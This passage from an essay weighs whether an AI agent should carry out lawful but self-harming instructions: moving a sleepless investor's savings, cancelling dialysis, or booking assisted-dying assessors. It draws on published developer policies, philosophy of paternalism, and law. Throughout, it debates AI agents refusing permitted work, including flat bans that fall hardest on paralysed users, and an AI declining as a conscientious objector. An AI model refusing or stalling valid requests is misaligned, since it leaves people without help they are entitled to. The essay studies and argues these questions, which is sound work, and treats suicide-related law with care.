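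"Not this week" is less clear. Assessors can be scarce, and a dying person who gives up Thursday's appointment could wait weeks for another and may not live that long. The appointment itself does no harm, so the agent should keep it for now, take no further steps and ask one question: "I've stopped. Shall I cancel Thursday, or try to move it?" If the user doesn't reply, the agent should leave the booking in place and do nothing more. The user can still choose not to attend, and if they do attend, the assessor will ask what they want.

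Because withdrawing is so easy, someone other than the user may do it. For example, a son who opposes assisted dying could type the withdrawal on his parent's phone. The agent should still stop first, because a short pause does much less harm than carrying on against the user's will. If it doubts that the user wrote the message, it should check with them directly before it cancels an appointment that would be hard to replace.

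If the user returns two weeks later and wants to go ahead after all, the agent should treat this as a new instruction. The old consent no longer applies, and the doctors may have to start parts of the procedure again. The user's history still counts, though, and wavering once after a year of steady conviction does not show that the conviction was false. The agent can book the assessors the same day, as it did the first time. The clinician in the room should ask the final question just before the act.

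## Whether valid consent is enough for an agent to act

Even if a user passes every check and confirms at the last moment, the agent may refuse because its developer has told it not to do what the user asks. Developers publish much of what they tell their models, and these published instructions show how much weight they give to consent.

### What developers tell their models

Under Anthropic's constitution, if a lawful activity would endanger only the user, Claude should weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Consent also counts in favour of helping. But Claude usually can't verify what users say about themselves, so Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response across all of them. When working as an agent, Claude should take special care before severe or irreversible actions,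 because that is when stopping to ask a human is most likely to be worth the delay.

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. An agent that sent every dialysis patient back to the clinic without listening could learn the same thing. But they accept that rules make most sense when errors would be severe, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when having no firm commitments would invite manipulation. All three conditions apply to cancelling life-sustaining treatment based on a typed conversation, so by their own criteria a firmer rule could be justified here than for most requests.

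OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the five values include minimising harm (accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions) and facilitating human agency (strengthening people's ability to choose and act for themselves). These two values conflict in the savings case. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

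OpenAI's new Model Spec fairly clearly leaves the decision to the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about models privately deciding what a user "really" wants, which OpenAI thinks risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it may not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

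OpenAI is stricter about self-harm and forbids its models to enable it. The October 2025 version of its Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed giving someone self-harm instructions as an example of how a model can do harm simply by obeying. It placed most of its rules against direct physical harm and lawbreaking at the "root" level, which no user can override. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company extended its self-harm section that same month to cover signs of delusions and mania.

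OpenAI has also told its models not to question users about their intent just to decide whether to refuse, and considers it overstepping for a model to call the police without being asked. Read literally, the rule on questions would forbid much of a consent check. It makes more sense as a rule against interrogating people who might misuse an answer. A consent check, however, is meant to find out whether the user understands and means the instruction. The 2026 revision leaves more room for such questions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

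One of OpenAI's examples, a sleepless user who wants flights booked, resembles the savings case, but a wasted air fare is a much smaller loss than a pension. The savings case is also harder because the 2026 revision moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he reports that Claude Opus found no practical change. If the investor can write "stop warning me and send it" in the same message as the instruction, the principle gives him little protection when he most needs it.

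Google's published policy for its Gemini app is shorter and mostly covers what the app may write. It prohibits instructions for suicide and other self-harm. Google also designed Gemini's agent to ask the user to confirm critical actions such as purchases, but this is not a consent check.

### Where the rules run out

None of the three developers has published an answer to the cases in this table.

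| Case | What favours acting | What favours refusing | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | It is lawful and the money is his | He can't undo it and may be manic or exhausted | How much doubt about his state justifies a delay, and for how long |
| Treatment | A capable patient may refuse care | The user will probably die | Whether cancelling treatment counts as self-harm |
| Assisted dying | The law allows it and assessors will examine the request | The process may end in death | Whether filing a lawful request enables self-harm |

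A default of inaction doesn't settle the treatment case either. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. But suppose the agent books the user's dialysis every month and reorders the prescriptions. Inaction could mean leaving that routine running, so that the agent keeps arranging treatment the user has refused, or it could mean booking nothing more, so that the treatment lapses as the user asked.

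Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A worked example about a calm patient who wants to stop dialysis would teach it more than another one about an angry email.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism stops a harmful choice if it isn't voluntary, or delays it long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism overrides the choice even when it is voluntary. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind, and thought it was hardly paternalism, because a choice that isn't voluntary isn't fully the person's own. He also wanted a choice to be more clearly voluntary when the harm was more likely, more serious or harder to reverse.

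Mill gave the standard illustration in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Anyone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, people should warn him and let him decide, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill made an exception for a child, a delirious person, or someone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

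The sleepless investor may fall under that last exception. On Mill's view, the agent can hold the transfer until the investor has slept, and on Feinberg's, it can question him to find out whether his choice is voluntary. Both responses are soft paternalism. If he has slept, knows what he could lose and still wants to go ahead, soft paternalism gives the agent no further reason to stop him.

The philosopher Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people predictably choose bad means to their own ends, and that governments may therefore ban some choices, such as smoking, if the ban serves people's long-term goals and its drawbacks are acceptable. Her argument has some force in the savings case, since the investor presumably wants a comfortable retirement and has picked a poor way to get it. It has much less force in the treatment case. If a patient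 wants to stop dialysis because life on it has become unbearable, stopping is an effective means to that end, so an agent that refused to help would have to claim that the patient has the wrong goal.

Conly was also defending laws, which voters can change. A company that wrote hard paternalism into an agent would be making similar rules for millions of people who had no vote on them.

### Permission and duty

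Mill and Feinberg were mostly concerned with people who stop others by law or by force, and an agent that declines to send the money does neither. If the user consents, sending it wouldn't wrong them, but that doesn't mean the agent must send it. Similarly, a builder can turn down the job of knocking down a wall even if the homeowner has agreed to it.

In a 2020 ruling on assisted suicide, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the right to decide on one's own death includes the freedom to use help that somebody offers, but that nobody has a duty to offer it.

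Refusing to help can still be paternalistic. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in a 2000 paper that paternalism depends largely on motive, and that people can practise it by withholding something as well as by interfering. A builder who turns down the job because he is busy isn't being paternalistic, but one who turns it down because he thinks the homeowner will regret losing the wall is substituting his judgement for hers on a matter that is hers to decide. By this test, a company that won't let its agent take part in anyone's death is acting paternalistically if it refuses because it thinks dialysis patients ought to want to live, but not if it refuses because of its own principles or legal position.

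Some roles also carry a duty to follow the customer's instructions. In 2018, fraudsters tricked Fiona Philipp into sending £700,000 from her Barclays account to the United Arab Emirates, and she argued that the bank should have protected her from her own instruction. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in 2023, holding that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear payment instruction, whether or not the payment is wise. The newer power to delay suspicious payments limits that duty but doesn't remove it.

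Whether an agent has a similar duty depends largely on what its operator has promised. OpenAI compares the model to a consultant who may do only what the client has authorised under an agreed scope of work. The client can also rely on that agreement. If a company sells an agent that "runs your finances", an investor who has passed the checks can fairly expect it to make the transfer. A company that doesn't want this duty should say so during set-up, when the user can still choose another agent.

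### A user who can act only through the agent

People who think the agent may refuse often add that refusing burdens the user very little. This is true of the investor, who can log in to his pension account and make the transfer himself.

Suppose, though, that the user in the treatment case is paralysed, lives alone between carers' visits and relies on speaking to the agent for almost everything, including phone calls. A patient who can use a phone could cancel every session in two minutes. If the agent refuses, this user would have to wait for a carer, explain a very private decision, and hope the carer agrees to make the call. A carer who disapproves might refuse, or tell the family. The agent's refusal therefore creates an obstacle for disabled users that nobody else faces, and lets the people around them block their decisions.

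Diane Pretty made a related argument in the British courts in 2001. She said the ban on assisting suicide discriminated against her because motor neurone disease had left her unable to end her life without help. The House of Lords rejected the argument, and so did the European Court of Human Rights in 2002. The courts accepted a blanket ban as a justified way to protect vulnerable people, even though it restricted most those who, like Pretty, couldn't act alone.

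The courts take a different view of refusing treatment. In 2002 the High Court in London heard the case of Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down and wanted doctors to withdraw the treatment keeping her alive. The judge found that she had capacity, that her physical dependence on others didn't weaken her right to refuse, and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully.

Dependence complicates the user's claim, because somebody who relies on others for food, washing and money is also easier to pressure. The agent may be the only one who ever asks what they want without a carer listening, so it has reason to check more carefully who is giving the instruction and why. Once it has checked, the risk of pressure isn't a reason to refuse, because refusing would take the choice away from the user just because somebody might have interfered with it.

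When a disabled person can act only through an agent, the agent is more like their hand or voice than like a builder who can turn down work, so its operator needs a much stronger reason to refuse. At the least, the agent should connect the user to the clinic and let them speak for themselves.

### Complicity and conscience

The operator may answer that its agent would be helping to cause a death. Philosophers who write about complicity usually consider how close the helper's act is to the harm, whether the harm would happen without that act, and whether the helper intends the harm. Booking assessors for a lawful assisted death is remote from the death, because several people will make their own decisions before it can happen. Cancelling dialysis through an automated system is much closer. In the savings case, the agent carries out the harmful act itself.

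This test is awkward to apply to a user who depends on the agent. If nobody else can cancel the treatment, the agent's help is indispensable, so the agent plays a larger part in the death. But for the same reason, a refusal harms that user more than it would harm anyone else. If agents had to avoid acts that couldn't happen without them, they would turn away the users who most need help.

Clinicians face the same conflict, and most assisted-dying laws let them decline to take part, usually with conditions. Ontario's medical regulator requires objecting doctors to make an effective referral to someone willing and available. Some objectors think that referring a patient is itself complicity, which is why doctors in Ontario challenged the rule in court, but the province's Court of Appeal upheld it in 2019. Ms B's doctors felt unable to do what she asked. The judge said that doctors in that position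 must find others who will, and Ms B moved to another hospital.

The case for conscientious objection applies poorly to software. The main reason to protect a doctor's conscience is that forcing people to take part in what they believe is killing seriously harms them. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude decline a task as a conscientious objector, but Askell and Carlsmith are unsure whether Claude has consciousness or moral status. Until more is known, an agent's objection is a weak reason to leave a patient without help. The people who build and run the agent have consciences, but few of them will know that a particular user exists.

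A doctor's refusal is also tolerable because the patient can see another doctor. If every large developer adopted the same ban, users would face something like a national law that no legislature had passed. Few companies will compete for customers who want to cancel dialysis, and those that do might compete by dropping the checks. OpenAI expected in 2025 that developers with overly restrictive rules would lose customers in an open market, which may be right for minor restrictions such as a ban on swearing.

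### One person and a policy for millions

A doctor judges an individual patient, whereas a developer decides in advance what the agent will do for everyone who sends a similar message. This is why Anthropic uses a thought experiment about 1,000 users.

Suppose a share *b* of the users who send an instruction have not validly consented. Acting on an invalid instruction does harm *H*, and refusing a valid one does harm *C*. If the agent must treat them all alike, acting does less harm overall when *bH* is smaller than (1 − *b*)*C*, or

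*b* < *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If wrongly acting is 50 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the agent should act only when fewer than 1 in 51 users lack valid consent. If 100 in 1,000 users lack it, the agent should refuse everyone. But if the agent first asks questions that correctly identify whether consent is valid 90% of the time, only about 1 in 80 of the users who pass would lack valid consent. That is below the limit, so the agent could act for them.

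When the harm is death, *H* may be 200 times *C*. The limit then falls to 1 in 201, and the same test is not good enough by itself. But if refusal harms the paralysed user five times as much, *H* is only 40 times *C* for that user. The limit rises to 1 in 41, and the test is good enough again. This assumes that the paralysed user is no more likely to be under pressure, which may be false.

These ratios are invented, and many people would deny that a death and a thwarted wish can be measured on the same scale. The arithmetic does show that a single rule for everyone can be wrong in both directions. But the imagined 1,000 users are grouped only by having typed "cancel my dialysis". Once the user has explained the decision, described what will happen and mentioned a letter to the kidney doctor in March, the relevant group is everyone who would give those answers and has that letter in their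 records. A far larger share of that group will have validly consented.

A capable patient can reasonably object that the agent refused because it judged her by other people who use the same words. Doctors rely on statistics too, but a patient can argue with a doctor and sometimes change the doctor's mind. An agent should be at least as open to argument, and users should be able to appeal its refusals to a human who can look at their individual case.

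One clear advantage of policy over individual judgement is that users can read it beforehand. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that widely used AI systems need a clear public framework for how they should behave. If an agent will never cancel treatment, a patient needs to know that before becoming dependent on the agent, while they can still arrange another way to cancel.

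### Criminal law

In many places, valid consent is no defence to assisting a suicide. In England and Wales, the Suicide Act 1961 sets a maximum of 14 years in prison for intentionally encouraging or assisting suicide, even if nobody dies. California makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Canada's Criminal Code goes further, and nobody can legally consent to have death inflicted on them, with exceptions for medical assistance in dying.

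Consent can still affect whether anyone faces trial. Under the 2010 prosecution policy on assisted suicide for England and Wales, one factor against prosecution is that the person had reached a voluntary, clear, settled and informed decision, and another is that the helper acted wholly out of compassion. Factors in favour include that the helper was paid, or helped several people who didn't know one another. The policy was written with relatives in mind, and both of these last factors would weigh against a company that charges for an agent used by millions, however careful its consent checks were.

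If a user in London asks the agent to book travel to Switzerland for an assisted death that is lawful there, English law can still treat the booking as assistance because the help was given in England. An agent that buys the ticket is in a different legal position from one that answers questions about Swiss law. A developer would need legal advice in each country before allowing the purchase.

Where assisting a suicide is a crime, a better consent check can increase the operator's legal exposure. Software can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to prove the necessary intention or knowledge in a person or, where the law allows it, a company. That would be difficult if the agent had booked a flight without knowing why. It would be easier if the log showed that the agent asked what the trip was for, received a clear answer and bought the ticket anyway. Many companies will therefore tell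 the agent to stop when suicide comes up.

English courts do not treat a capable patient who refuses life-sustaining care as attempting suicide, or the doctors who respect that refusal as assisting suicide. An agent that passes the refusal to the clinic is probably not assisting suicide either, though I know of no court ruling on this.

Assisted-dying laws protect people who help within the rules. Canada exempts anyone who helps a doctor or nurse practitioner provide a lawful assisted death, and California exempts conduct that complies with its End of Life Option Act. Neither exemption mentions software, but an operator whose agent finds a willing doctor and books an appointment has a good argument that the exemptions cover it.

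### Civil liability

Companies are more likely to be sued than prosecuted. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomous operation as a standalone defence. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Neither law settles how courts should divide responsibility between the user and the companies involved.

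Yao proposes looking in the interaction log for the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In March 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to approach people, and it departed from that authorisation when it committed him to pay.

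That approach is much less useful when an instruction harms the user, because the agent does exactly what the user authorised. In the savings case, the log would contain no departure from his instructions. A court would instead have to consider matters such as whether the agent explained the risk, noticed that the user hadn't slept, or persuaded him to raise the amount from 5% of his savings to all of them. Yao covers part of this by proposing to apply the law on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation when a person follows an AI system's recommendations. His proposed standard for a "Reasonable Agent" also includes checking the user's constraints, being open about uncertainty, confirming steps with the user and keeping a log, most of which a consent check would do anyway.

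Other recent statutes cover chatbot conversations with users in crisis. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. It also lets injured people sue. New York has had a similar requirement for AI companions since November 2025. These laws apply to companion products, so an agent that only pays bills may fall outside them. They also don't specify how an agent should handle a calm adult's instruction to stop treatment.

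The best-known lawsuits also involve crises. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide. They allege that the product was defective and the company negligent. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed that month, most about adults. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old, a federal judge in Florida let most claims go ahead in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

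A settlement sets no precedent, and none of these plaintiffs argues that a company should have respected a valid choice to die. They claim that a chatbot failed someone who was in no position to make that choice, or made that person's condition worse. The suits therefore give strong reasons for an agent to recognise a crisis and stop, but little guidance on the dialysis patient who has been thinking about that choice since March.

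Traditional American law treats a suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between the defendant and the death unless the defendant caused the state of mind behind it or had a special duty of care. Under this rule, evidence that the choice was voluntary and informed would help the company in a civil case. The same evidence could hurt it in a criminal case, which makes it hard for its lawyers to say how thorough the consent check should be.

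### Never act, act after checks, or help with supervised steps

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what an agent should do. This table sets out the main positions.

| Position | Savings case | Treatment case | Assisted-dying case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never carry out a self-harming instruction | Explain the risk and refuse | Leave the bookings alone and give the clinic's number | Give information only |
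| Act after checks | Send the money once he has slept and confirmed | Cancel after questions and a short wait | Do whatever the law allows an agent to do |
| Help only with lawful steps that a human supervises | Prepare the transfer for the pension provider's staff to confirm | Pass the refusal to clinic staff, who make the cancellation | Find a doctor and book the assessors |

A flat ban on carrying out self-harming instructions is predictable, hard to talk an agent out of, and avoids the worst errors. But it also blocks every valid request, which is worst for users who have no other way to act. The ban also needs a definition of self-harm. If risking one's savings counts, the agent can't help someone put everything into a restaurant. If it doesn't count, the ban doesn't protect the sleepless investor.

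Acting after checks follows Mill and Feinberg most closely, because the agent carries out the instruction once it has good evidence that the choice is the user's own. Its weakness is the quality of that evidence. This may be acceptable when only money is at stake, since a waiting period catches many temporary states of mind and a court can award compensation. But if the instruction would lead to the user's death, the company would be relying on a test that nobody has validated.

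The case for supervised steps is that the agent doesn't have to be the final judge. Clinic staff can hear the patient's voice, and assessors have a legal duty to examine the request. The user still gets help, including with the forms and phone calls that exhaust ill people. But much depends on the supervisor. A clerk who approves everything adds no protection, and a nurse who never returns the call blocks the request without deciding on it. In the savings case there may be no human to ask, because the pension provider's system is also automated.

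Different instructions can call for different positions. Supervised steps suit the treatment and assisted-dying cases, where trained people already exist and the agent's own judgement is least trustworthy. Checks followed by action suit the savings case. A ban is right for any act by the agent that would directly end a life, since even assisted-dying laws reserve that act for the patient or a clinician. A ban is also right for instructions from anyone in a suicidal crisis, whom the agent should help to reach a person at once.

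For the paralysed user, supervision must have a deadline. The agent can pass the refusal to the clinic the same day, in the user's own words, and call a nurse so the user can speak to them directly. If nobody has answered by the next morning, it should try the kidney doctor, then the hospital's complaints office or an independent advocate, and tell the user each time what it has done. Meanwhile, it shouldn't order transport to a session the user has said they won't attend.
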